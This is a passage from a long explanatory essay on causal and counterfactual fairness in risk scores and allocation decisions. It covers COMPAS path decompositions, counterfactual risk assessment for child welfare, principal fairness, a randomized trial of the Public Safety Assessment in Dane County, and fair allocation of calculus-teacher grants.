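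*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies rank matching to a series of decisions. The motivating example is a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse, in which software chose each week between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the software might assign them fewer counsellor calls even without knowing their ethnicity. Because a patient's condition also depends on earlier weeks and calls, the method reconstructs the counterfactual history one step at a time.

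*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct a predictor's outputs without retraining it, which an institution that bought the predictor may be unable to do. Among students with similar inferred ability, the method ranks each student's prediction within their own group, then replaces it with the average prediction at that rank across groups. In the counterfactual used here, a student's ability stays fixed, but chance factors, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, are drawn again.

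They reran the law school data for Black and white students. Fair K's error was 8.6% larger than an unrestricted model's, and their own predictor's was 5.4% larger. Both removed more than 99% of the measured unfairness. Their predictor is more accurate because it keeps some information about each student besides inferred ability. But when they inferred ability with a neural network instead of the 2017 causal model, their method removed only 80% of the unfairness. They warn that bias may remain if the inferred ability still partly reflects race.

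Neural networks can also carry out the three steps. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025), Kher and colleagues train one network to infer background factors and another to generate counterfactual records. They then penalise the predictor during training whenever its predictions for the actual and counterfactual records have different distributions. The method allows for complicated equations, but the user still has to supply the causal graph.

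In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a protected attribute that affected the outcome, and calculated what the outcome would have been without that effect. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the unaffected outcome from the affected data. For a new dataset, the user has to specify only which column is the protected attribute. On the law school data, changing race altered FairPFN's predicted probabilities by less than 0.05 for every student.

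That result depends more on causal assumptions than it appears to, because the researchers calculated the effect of changing race from an assumed causal graph. FairPFN also handles only one attribute with two values, and on the law school data, removing the effect of race strengthened the link between predictions and sex. Training on artificial causal models doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make predictions fair. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) studied TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor trained on such models but without FairPFN's fair outcomes, and found only moderate and inconsistent improvements in fairness.

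A language model can supply the causal guesses instead. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used TabPFN to predict rearrest for 6,172 people in the COMPAS data. They made counterfactual records in two ways. One changed only race, which assumes that race has no effect on a person's arrest record. The other also had a small language model change any facts that race would plausibly have affected. The researchers discarded about 23% of the language model's records because they conflicted with a causal structure that an algorithm had estimated from the data.

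They then compared TabPFN's internal activity on actual and counterfactual records, and adjusted that activity to counteract the difference. With the language model's records, the average change in predicted risk when race changed fell by 4.6 percentage points, with no significant loss of accuracy. With the records in which only race changed, an adjustment of the same strength increased that average change by 16.5 points. Even with the language model's records, the improvements across the experiments came mainly from reducing the direct influence of race, while its influence through other facts often stayed the same or grew slightly. This is a serious limitation, because the unfairness in the arrests example came entirely from that indirect influence.

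Researchers can also check how much a verdict on fairness depends on the choice of causal graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to check individually. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) run a search algorithm on many resampled versions of the data and report the range of results from the graphs it finds. The user can rule out implausible arrows, such as one from income to place of birth. In an experiment with artificial data, specifying that the protected attribute came first made the results much more consistent. But wrongly forbidding one of the arrows from that attribute also kept the range narrow and made the predictor look fairer, so a narrow range doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

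## Tracing the causes of the racial gap in COMPAS data

Under full counterfactual fairness, a court could use very little of a defendant's file, because race has probably influenced most of it. Many people would want a court to disregard arrests that resulted from heavier policing, but far fewer would want it to disregard convictions for crimes the defendant did commit, even if discrimination helped lead him to commit them. Some researchers therefore tried to measure how much of the racial gap arises through each causal route, so that a court could forbid some routes and permit others.

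Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along causal routes that people have decided to forbid. Which routes to forbid depends on the setting. For example, a strength test may be a reasonable route from sex to a hiring decision in construction but not in accounting.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A direct effect is the change in a prediction when someone's race changes but everything else about them stays the same. An indirect effect works through something that race has altered, such as a criminal record. A spurious effect is the part of a gap that comes from differences between the groups that race did not cause. Age is the main example in Broward County, where Black defendants were younger on average.

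In the arrests example, a man's score is his recorded arrests multiplied by ten. His group has no direct effect on the score because it is not in the formula. It affects the score only indirectly, by two paths, one through heavier policing and the other through poverty and conduct. If people in the more heavily policed group also happened to be younger, and young people offend more, the groups' scores would also differ for a spurious reason. That difference does not count under counterfactual fairness, because changing a man's group would not change his age.

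Path-specific fairness relaxes the test by changing a person's race only along the forbidden causal routes. A prediction passes if it stays the same. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when every route is forbidden. If a court forbids the policing route and permits the conduct route, a score based on the man's true conduct passes, although it fails counterfactual fairness.

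The mathematics requires imagining people who are partly in one group and partly in another. Researchers write Ŷ(*a*, W(*a*′)) for the prediction a person would get if the score treated him as a member of group *a*, but his record, W, was the one he would have had in group *a*′. For a white defendant, the direct effect of being Black is:

Ŷ(Black, W(white)) − Ŷ(white, W(white))

In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim used such mixtures to split an observed gap into three parts that add up exactly, a result that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents as the causal explanation formula. One version has four steps:

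1. Take the average prediction for white defendants.
2. Change their race but keep their records. The average moves by the direct effect.
3. Let their records change too, to what they would have been. The average moves again, by the indirect effect.
4. Replace them with the actual Black defendants. The remaining difference is the spurious effect.

The steps start at one group's real average and end at the other's, so they must add up to the gap. But each step's share of the gap can depend on the order of the steps. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) recommend averaging the results from two orders for the direct and indirect effects.

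### Estimates from Broward County

Nabi and Shpitser used ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants. In their causal graph, race can affect reoffending directly or through earlier convictions, while age and sex are background variables. For illustration, they permitted the effect through convictions and forbade the direct one. They estimated that a white defendant's odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if he had been Black with the same convictions. An ordinary predictor would include this effect in its forecasts, so they trained one that kept the ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. It correctly predicted 66.4% of test cases, compared with 67.8% for an unrestricted predictor and 64.0% for one that left race out.

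Nabi and Shpitser's result for COMPAS itself is less convincing. They did not have Northpointe's formula, so they built an imitation that predicted COMPAS scores from convictions, age and sex. They then estimated that race had a direct effect of 2.1 and called Northpointe's model severely discriminatory. But the imitation didn't use race, so changing only a defendant's race could not change its predictions. The effect appeared because they put the imitation inside a larger model that did include race and had to match the imitation only on average across races. The figure of 2.1 may therefore be weak evidence about COMPAS.

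The word "direct" can be misleading here. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so race has no direct effect in the formula itself. In an analysis of the Broward data, however, a direct effect covers every route from race to the score that bypasses the few facts on file, including any route through interview answers missing from ProPublica's data.

Plečko and Bareinboim drew a slightly larger graph, in which age and sex are correlated with race but not caused by it. Juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the charge may depend on race, because of bias in policing and the courts. Any of these factors may affect reoffending. The researchers also assume that no unmeasured cause links these factors in a way that would distort the results.

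In a later paper, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, estimated the effects on both actual reoffending and Northpointe's predictions. They compared white defendants with everyone else. The figures are percentage points added to the non-white rate, with 95% margins of error:

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
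| Direct | −0.1 (± 2.6) | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect, through the record and charge | 5.1 (± 1.2) | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (± 1.5) | 3.8 (± 1.6) |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in reoffending, and most of the excess is direct. Some of it could come from the interview answers, and some from converting scores into yes-or-no predictions. In the earlier example of a court that knew everyone's true risk, that conversion turned a 12-point gap in base rates into a 30-point gap in high-risk labels.

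Most of the spurious part comes from age. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), which uses the same graph and a slightly different measure, attributes 2.2 points of the gap in reoffending to age and 0.4 to sex. This supports Rudin and colleagues' emphasis on age.

### Which routes to permit

The size of the discrimination depends on which routes a court accepts. Adding up the forbidden parts gives:

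| What the court permits | Discriminatory part of the gap in predictions | Same part of the gap in reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Age and sex | 13.7 points | 5.0 points |
| The record and charge | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Age, sex, the record and charge | 6.0 points | About 0 |

Permitting only age and sex comes closest to counterfactual fairness, although these figures are averages and the full test applies to each defendant.

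Plečko and Bareinboim add that predictions may differ by race along a permitted route only as much as actual reoffending does. They imagine a court in Broward that permits the route through age and sex but forbids the direct route and the route through the record. Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden routes. They pass on the route through age and sex, because the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 points could easily be due to chance. *Mind the Gap* (2024) considers a more lenient court that also permits the route through the record, and the predictions still fail on the direct route.

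This approach also offers another way to see the conflict between equal treatment of groups and Northpointe's standard. If a court lets no factor justify a difference between groups, a predictor has to flag the same share of each. If it allows every factor, the predictor should reproduce the real differences between groups, which brings it close to calibration. Plečko and Bareinboim trained predictors on the Broward data for several choices in between. The more factors they allowed, the better calibrated and more accurate the predictors became, and the larger the gap between groups. The court still faces a tradeoff, but it can decide whether age or a criminal record should count, which is easier to debate than a choice between statistical measures.

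*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) reports that, on the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect of race, which runs through the defendant's record, lowers a predictor's accuracy the most. Removing the spurious effect lowers it about half as much, and removing the direct effect lowers it by almost nothing.

Requiring equal rates without examining the causal paths behind the gap can leave discrimination in place. Plečko and Bareinboim applied three standard gap-reducing methods to the Broward data. All three shrank the gap considerably, but they did not reliably remove the effects along the separate paths, which can persist if they offset each other. For example, a predictor might add points for being Black and subtract a similar number for being young.

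None of these graphs separates policing from conduct, the distinction many people care about most. An earlier conviction looks the same in the data whether it reflects an unusually serious crime or unusually close attention from the police. A court that accepts "the record" as a permitted route therefore permits the influence of both. The condition for permitted routes has the same weakness, because the "actual reoffending" that predictions have to match is a count of new arrests.

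### Scoring Black offenders as if they were white

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) proposes an algorithm that closes all the routes at once, without measuring any of them, by treating Black offenders as if they were white. The algorithm learns to forecast arrests for violent crime from white offenders' records. Before it scores a Black offender, it uses a technique called optimal transport to convert his record into a corresponding white one, while changing the records as little as possible overall. If the record were only a number of arrests, this would mean matching ranks, as in the earlier example of girls' and boys' test scores. The researchers tested the method on 300,000 people at their first court appearance in a large American city.

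Treating everyone as if they were Black would also be equal treatment, so someone has to choose the baseline. Berk and colleagues chose the white one because it can make Black offenders better off on average without making white offenders worse off. They hope this will make the reform politically acceptable, though they recognise that some will see it as unequal treatment. Their reasoning leaves out potential victims, who could be harmed if part of the difference in records reflects conduct. Converting the records would then understate some people's risk, and more of those people would go free.

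Berk and colleagues point out that anyone can check whether an algorithm gives Black and white offenders the same mix of forecasts, because that doesn't require knowing what happened afterwards. Checking whether its errors are equally common in both groups is harder, because the recorded outcomes are arrests under current policing. A fair check would use the arrests that Black offenders would have had if the police had treated them as white. They prove that this requires untestable assumptions, such as that people would keep the same risk ranking if their race changed.

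### When important causes are missing

Splitting a gap into routes becomes unreliable when the data leave out a common cause of people's records and their later arrests. Suppose 60% of people in a heavily policed group have a criminal record, compared with 20% of everyone else, and the police later rearrest exactly the people with records. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **The record matters.** Employers reject people with records, and those people reoffend because they can't find work. The whole 40-point gap in rearrests runs through the record.
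- **The record doesn't matter.** People differ in how often they take risks, which nobody has measured, and the two groups are alike in this respect. Both times, the police arrest the biggest risk-takers, 60% of the watched group and 20% of everyone else. Wiping out the old records would change nothing, so the whole gap bypasses them.

The data are the same under both explanations. If a court permits the route through the record, none of the gap is discriminatory under the first explanation, and all of it is under the second.

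Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the causal assumptions together determine its value. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the three average effects are identifiable under their graph, which rules out hidden common causes like risk-taking. Effects on individual defendants are generally not identifiable even then. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which is supposed to hold for each individual.

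Nabi and Shpitser suggest that researchers try to measure hidden causes, or estimate the combined effect of the forbidden route and some others, if that combination is identifiable. The combined effect is a useful upper limit only if all the routes change the outcome in the same direction. If these approaches fail, researchers can sometimes calculate a range of possible values. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the graph until the answer becomes calculable, which they describe as "redefining success".

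Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculated such ranges for the Broward data in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They reduced every variable to two values, such as whether a COMPAS score was above 5, and compared Black defendants with everyone else. An algorithm inferred possible causal graphs from the correlations, and the researchers used background knowledge to choose one. In that graph, race and the score were linked only by hidden common causes, with no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were therefore zero, and COMPAS satisfied counterfactual fairness. The spurious effect was between 23 and 28 percentage points, enough to account for the whole 25-point gap.

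Rho and colleagues still consider this unfair, because the hidden causes could include facts such as a defendant's postal code. The zeros deserve more scrutiny than the range because they came from the graph, not from any estimate of the effects. A correlation between race and criminal records could mean that race affects records or that something else affects both. The graph excludes the first possibility, but it is hard to believe that a defendant's race never influenced how the police or courts built up his record. Plečko and Bareinboim instead assumed that race affects records and that there are no hidden causes, and they found substantial direct and indirect effects.

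The ranges can also be too wide to be very useful. The graph did include a direct route from age to the score, but being over 30 could directly lower the chance of a high score by as much as 24 points or make practically no difference.

### Facts that judges help to create

Many researchers worry about hidden causes, so they control for every legal fact they can find, which means comparing only people who match on all of them. This can make an estimate worse. In the arrests example, if two men each have five arrests, the one in the watched group has behaved better than the one outside it. If a court gave them the same sentence, it would look impartial to a researcher who controlled for arrests.

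*Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* (Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, 2025) shows how this problem affects studies of judges. Some facts, such as the type of drug, are fixed before the judge sees the case, but judges decide others themselves, such as whether an offender's remorse is genuine. If a prejudiced judge is slower to believe Black offenders, a study that compares only offenders with the same recorded remorse will miss part of the prejudice. But a study that ignores remorse may count a real difference between offenders as prejudice. Neither choice gives a reliable estimate, so the paper recommends reporting results for many combinations of controls.

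They did this for 72,943 federal drug trafficking sentences from 2020 to 2023. Five of the controls were facts that officials help to shape or that differ between courts: the final offence level, the final criminal history category, detention before trial, a reduction for helping prosecutors and the court district. The table gives sentence lengths relative to those of white offenders:

| | Without the five controls | With all five | Middle 95% of 31 combinations |
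|---|---|---|---|
| Black offenders | 9% longer | 6% longer | 4% to 12% longer |
| Hispanic offenders | 11% shorter | 5% longer | 18% shorter to 18% longer |

Whether the courts appear to favour Hispanic offenders or discriminate against them depends on the choice of controls. The result for Black offenders is much more stable. It reflects prosecutors' decisions as well as judges', because almost all drug cases end in a plea agreement.

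Pina-Sánchez and colleagues also tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the longer sentences given to Black offenders. They used a different statistical model, which estimated that Black offenders' sentences were 15.7% longer without the five controls and 6.4% longer with them. An unmeasured factor could account for the entire difference if it explained 4.1% of the remaining variation in both race and sentence length, or 2.3% with the five controls included. These thresholds are low, and the data omitted the quantity of drugs, which strongly affects sentences. The researchers cite evidence that the quantities seized did not differ by race, and conclude that the result may indicate direct discrimination if that holds for their cases. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence dates from 2001 to 2003.

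The facts a study should control for also depend on whose discrimination it investigates. A defendant's earlier convictions are already fixed when COMPAS calculates his score, so a study of the score alone can reasonably compare people with the same convictions. But police, prosecutors and judges helped produce those convictions, so a study of the whole criminal justice system can't treat them as neutral facts.

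## Asking what the decision itself would change

Researchers test for counterfactual fairness by imagining the same person with a different race or sex. Others keep the person the same and imagine a different decision, such as a judge releasing a defendant instead of detaining him, or a school giving a pupil a tutor. Courts and schools use risk scores to make decisions like these, so they need to know what each option would lead to.

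### Two pupils with the same risk

Statisticians call what would happen to a person under each option a potential outcome. Y⁰ is the outcome without an intervention, and Y¹ is the outcome with it. Everyone has both potential outcomes, but only one happens, so nobody can observe how a pupil who had a tutor would have done without one. Potential outcomes are still easier to study than a change of race, because a school can assign tutors by lottery and compare the results.

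Suppose two pupils, Anna and Ben, each have a 10% risk of not graduating. Anna's risk is low because a staff member works with her every day. Ben gets no extra help and hardly needs any.

| | Risk without daily support | Risk with daily support | Risk the pupil shows now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who has support | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben, who has none | 10% | 8% | 10% |

A score of 10% for both pupils is an accurate forecast as long as nothing changes, but it is a bad guide to who needs support. A school that took Anna's 10% to mean she was safe might give her support to someone else, and her risk would rise to 60%. (Nevada schools later made a similar complaint about funding, that success loses them money.)

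Knowing everyone's risk without support would protect Anna, but it wouldn't show who would gain most from support. A third pupil, Cara, might face a risk of 70% without support and 68% with it, so support would help her much less than Anna even though she is in more danger.

### Scores trained on people who got help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, argue that most risk scores would make the mistake about Anna. Developers usually fit a formula to everyone in the old records, including people who got help. If the help worked, the formula gives low scores to new people who resemble those it helped, so it understates risk most for the people who respond best to help.

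Their remedy is to predict Y⁰ by training the score only on people who got no intervention. This assumes that helping one person doesn't affect another's outcome, that every kind of person had some chance of getting no help, and that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without help. The last assumption is untestable and often doubtful. If staff gave support to pupils who seemed distressed but nobody recorded the distress, the pupils without support were at lower risk than supported pupils with the same records. The new score will then still understate the risk of pupils like Anna.

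Checking such a score is also difficult, because Y⁰ is missing for everyone who got help. Coston and her co-authors fill the gap with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets help. Let *s* be the predicted risk without help and π the probability of getting help. The estimate of Y⁰ is *s* for people who got help, and for everyone else it is:

*s* + (Y − *s*) / (1 − π)

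Suppose a child welfare hotline received reports about 400 similar families. The agency investigated 300 of them, so π, the probability of investigation, is 75%. Of the other 100, 60 had another report within six months. If the risk model wrongly predicts a 50% risk without investigation, its predictions for those 100 families are 10 points too low on average. Each of the 100 represents four families, so the correction raises the average for all 400 to 60%. If the model had correctly predicted 60%, its errors would have averaged zero, and a wrong value of π would not have changed the estimate. The estimator therefore works if either the risk model or the model for π is right.

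The researchers first tried their approach on 100,000 artificial cases in which they knew what would happen both with and without treatment. The bad outcome would have occurred in 40% of cases without treatment and 4% with it. Because 55% of people got treatment, only 17% actually had the bad outcome. The ordinary score looked better than the new one when judged against what actually happened, but was worse when judged against the true outcomes without treatment (Y⁰).

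They then used data on more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 facts about each call. The ordinary score predicted whether a family would be reported again within six months, and the new score predicted whether this would happen if the county did not investigate. According to the doubly robust estimates, the new score was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the ordinary score understated the risk for both. A standard check against recorded outcomes would have suggested that the new score was badly calibrated by race, because the county investigated Black families more often and investigation reduced their recorded risk.

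These estimates rely on the untestable assumption, so Coston and colleagues also looked at which children the county later placed outside their homes. In pairs of one child the county placed and one it investigated but did not place, the new score was higher for the placed child 62% of the time. The ordinary score was higher for the placed child 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If the county had used the new score to select the riskiest half of calls for investigation, about its current share, it would have caught 73% of the placed children, compared with only about half using the ordinary score. These results support the new score, but 62% is modest, and placement reflects social workers' judgment as well as danger to the child.

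### Counterfactual equalized odds

Help can also distort comparisons between groups. In one of the paper's examples, a school offers tutoring at the same time as girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. Suppose 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and 10 of those boys receive it. A score that perfectly identifies who would fail without help would have 10 apparent false positives among the 90 boys who pass, a rate of 11%, and none among the girls. ProPublica's test would show a bias against boys even though the score was correct for every student.

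The solution is to count errors against Y⁰. A score satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if people with the same Y⁰ are equally likely to get the high-risk label in every group:

Pr(high-risk label | Y⁰, group) = Pr(high-risk label | Y⁰)

Equalising the recorded error rates instead can make matters worse. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a school district where 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils would fail without a tutor. Among pupils who need a tutor, 60% of the minority group and 40% of the majority group already have one. The district introduces a score with a recorded false positive rate of 10% and a recorded false negative rate of 20% in both groups.

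Suppose tutoring always works. The minority pupils who needed a tutor and had one all passed, so the records count them as successes, and the score labels only 10% of pupils like them. It labels 80% of pupils like those who went without and failed:

| Pupils who would fail without a tutor | Had a tutor before the score | Get the high-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 60% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% |
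| Majority | 40% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52% |

If the district now gives tutors only to pupils with the label, minority pupils in need are much worse off than before, while majority pupils are better off. The minority pupils are worse off whenever tutoring prevents more than about half of the failures that would otherwise occur.

Mishler and colleagues offer a way to repair an existing score without access to its formula. Their method changes some people's labels at random, with probabilities that depend on their group and original label. It chooses the probabilities that minimize harm from errors while keeping the gaps in counterfactual error rates below a limit set by the user. The repair uses the protected attribute openly, and two people with the same record can receive different labels by chance. It also leaves the conflict between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards unresolved,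 because the impossibility results apply to Y⁰ as they do to recorded outcomes.

### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds treats Anna and Cara alike if both would fail without support, even if support would save only Anna. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a definition that takes both potential outcomes into account. They divide defendants into four types:

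| | Would offend if released | Would not offend if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Would offend if detained** | Dangerous | Backlash |
| **Would not offend if detained** | Preventable | Safe |

(People can commit crimes in jail, and detention might provoke some who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble.) A decision satisfies principal fairness if, within each type, the share of people detained is the same in every group. In an example with 500 people in each group, the court meets this condition:

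| Type | Group A, detained | Group B, detained | Share detained in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Safe | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The same decisions fail counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would offend if released, the court detains 190 of 290 in group A, or 66%, and 160 of 260 in group B, or 62%. The rates differ because a larger share of these people are dangerous rather than preventable in group A than in group B. The two definitions agree if nobody can offend while detained.

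Principal fairness compares groups and does not require good decisions. The court in the example detains 80% of the people whose crimes detention would not prevent but only half of those whose crimes it would prevent, and it still passes because these rates are the same for both groups. The definition is also hard to check, since nobody can observe what the same defendant would do both if detained and if released. Imai and Jiang show how to estimate the rates, assuming that detention never causes crime and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

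### A randomized trial in Dane County

An experiment can show how a score changes decisions, unlike studies of old records. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit.

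A clerk gave each case the next number in order. If the number was even, the judge got a printout with the scores and recommendation, and if it was odd, the judge got nothing. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
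| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The PSA made little difference overall. It may have affected men and women differently, although it does not use gender. With the PSA, 28% of men and 16% of women had to pay cash bail, compared with 26% and 21% without it. Imai and colleagues estimated the gap between men and women with similar potential outcomes, as principal fairness requires, and found that the PSA probably widened it. They found no significant change in the gap between white and non-white men. The gender result is tentative because only 400 of the cases involved women, and the data did not include information judges sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family.

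To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers need to count the judge's mistakes. If a correct decision means requiring cash bail only from people who would otherwise miss court or offend, half of the mistakes are invisible, because nobody knows what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that the experiment gets around this problem:

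1. The invisible mistakes are people who had to pay cash bail but would have behaved well on a signature bond. Their number equals everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those who got one and did behave well.
2. The share of people who would have behaved well is the same, on average, with and without the PSA, because case numbers decided who was in which group.
3. This unknown share therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They only need outcomes for people with signature bonds.

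For missed court dates, the first-year counts give (221 − 484) / 948 − (218 − 487) / 943, so the judge's error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the PSA. The same calculation for new crimes gives a rate about 1.7 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in a slightly updated version of the data.

Judges paid some attention to the recommendations, agreeing with them in 75.5% of cases when they had the printout and 69.9% when they did not. Following the recommendations automatically would probably have been worse than letting judges decide. Without seeing the recommendations, judges required cash bail in 25% of cases, while the PSA's formula recommended it in 36%. The researchers found that the recommendations alone would have produced significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and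 violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. This result assumes that unnecessary cash bail is as bad as a missed court date or a new crime. In the earlier analysis, the harsher recommendations did better only if a new crime was counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

### Calculus teachers for New York City schools

The study closest to a school grant, *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), combines both kinds of counterfactual. In its hypothetical example, the US Department of Education can pay for calculus teachers at 25 of 345 New York City high schools and wants to increase the share of students who take a college entrance exam. The researchers used data on real schools to estimate the grants' effects, starting from a situation in which no school offers calculus.

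Schools often let students from nearby schools take classes that their own school lacks, so a grant can help several schools. The model therefore predicts exam-taking at each school from four things:

- how close the nearest grant-funded calculus class is, among the school itself and its five nearest neighbours
- how close the nearest school with other advanced courses is
- how many counsellors the school has
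- the racial mix of its students, which also changes the effect of the other three

Only the closest calculus class counts, so a second grant to a nearby school adds little. Ranking schools one by one would miss these effects, so a computer has to compare whole sets of 25 schools.

Choosing the set with the largest total benefit favours schools that already have an advantage. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a subsidy for moving to a better-connected neighbourhood. The subsidy raises a person's income over ten years by $100,000, or by $150,000 if the person belongs to a group that employers favour. If there is money for only one subsidy, maximising total income always means giving it to someone from the favoured group.

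To prevent this, the researchers limit what they call counterfactual privilege. Let **z** be the full list of grants, *a* a school's actual racial mix and *a*′ an alternative. For every school, the expected share of students taking the exam must satisfy:

E[Y(*a*, **z**)] − E[Y(*a*′, **z**)] < τ

The test compares a school's result under a funding plan with the result it would have if its students were all Black, all Hispanic or all white. The grants stay the same in the comparison, so the difference is the advantage that the school gets from its racial mix under that plan. In the subsidy example, someone from the favoured group would gain $50,000 less from the subsidy if they belonged to the other group, so any limit of $50,000 or less rules out giving it to them. The limit applies only to advantages, because limiting disadvantages too could block grants to the schools that discrimination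 had harmed.

Without the limit, 23 of the 25 grants went to majority-white schools. At the strictest setting shown, a τ of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points of exam-taking, the grants went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools. Loosening the limit to 9.7 points gave grants to more majority-white schools, fewer majority-Hispanic schools and about the same number of majority-Black schools. The choice of τ largely determines who gets the money, and the method does not specify its value. A stricter limit can never increase the total predicted benefit and will usually reduce it.

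The model estimates the effect of a calculus teacher from existing differences between schools, but schools that offer calculus may already have more students who plan to go to college. If this is especially true of majority-white schools, the model will exaggerate how much they gain from a grant.

The limit also covers a school's whole advantage from race, including any part that existed before the grants. If a calculus teacher helped every school equally, no choice of schools could reduce that advantage, and a strict limit τ might rule out every plan. Kusner and colleagues attribute this to the type of grant, since an algorithm can't fix an intervention that doesn't affect the disparity.

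*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) studies the same hypothetical grants with new data on 490 New York City schools. Its method can select a completely different set of schools because it has a different goal and models the causes differently, so researchers who agree that the money should reduce inequality may still disagree about every school that should receive it.

### Passing one test and failing the other

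Coston and her co-authors argue that testing fairness by changing the protected attribute would be counterproductive when the decision is whether to help someone. They describe a girl who is likely to fail because parents or teachers have given her less support than they would have given a boy. If a school scored her as if she had been a boy all along, it might conclude that she doesn't need a tutor.

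Suppose a school has 100 girls and 100 boys. Without a tutor, 30 of the girls and 20 of the boys would fail, and 10 of those girls would have passed if they had been boys. The school could label pupils in two ways:

| | Girls with the label | Boys with the label | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everyone who would fail without a tutor | 30 | 20 | Fails | Passes |
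| Label everyone who would fail without a tutor as a boy | 20 | 20 | Passes | Fails |

The first policy fails counterfactual fairness because 10 girls would not have been given the label if they had been boys. The second gives every pupil the same label whatever their sex, but it finds all of the boys who need a tutor and only two thirds of the girls who do. Both policies use perfect information, so better data would not remove the conflict.

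The tests can also disagree when the protected attribute has no effect on anyone's need or risk. In Imai and Jiang's example, a court detains people based on a characteristic that is more common in one group but not caused by group membership, much as youth was more common among Black defendants in Broward. A rule that uses only this characteristic therefore passes counterfactual fairness. But it detains 84% of one group and 36% of the other, even among people of the same type, so it fails principal fairness. If the court sets a stricter threshold for one group, it detains 36% of both, and the rule passes principal fairness. The rule then fails counterfactual fairness, because 40% of people would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

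The argument about the girl is less persuasive when the decision imposes a burden. Suppose the 200 pupils are defendants from two groups, failing means committing a new crime, and the court detains everyone with the label. The first policy detains 10 people whose risk comes from discrimination against them, while the second releases them and they commit new crimes.

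## Objections to imagining a different race or sex

Some critics doubt that the phrase "if she had been a boy" has a clear meaning, even though it is easy to write into an equation. Others accept the phrase but object to the policies that follow from it. Still others think the causal tests amount to a much simpler requirement, that institutions select every group at the same rate.

### What would have to change?

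In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation". By that standard, race can't be a cause, because nobody can manipulate a person's race. The slogan doesn't settle the matter by itself, since people reason sensibly about causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

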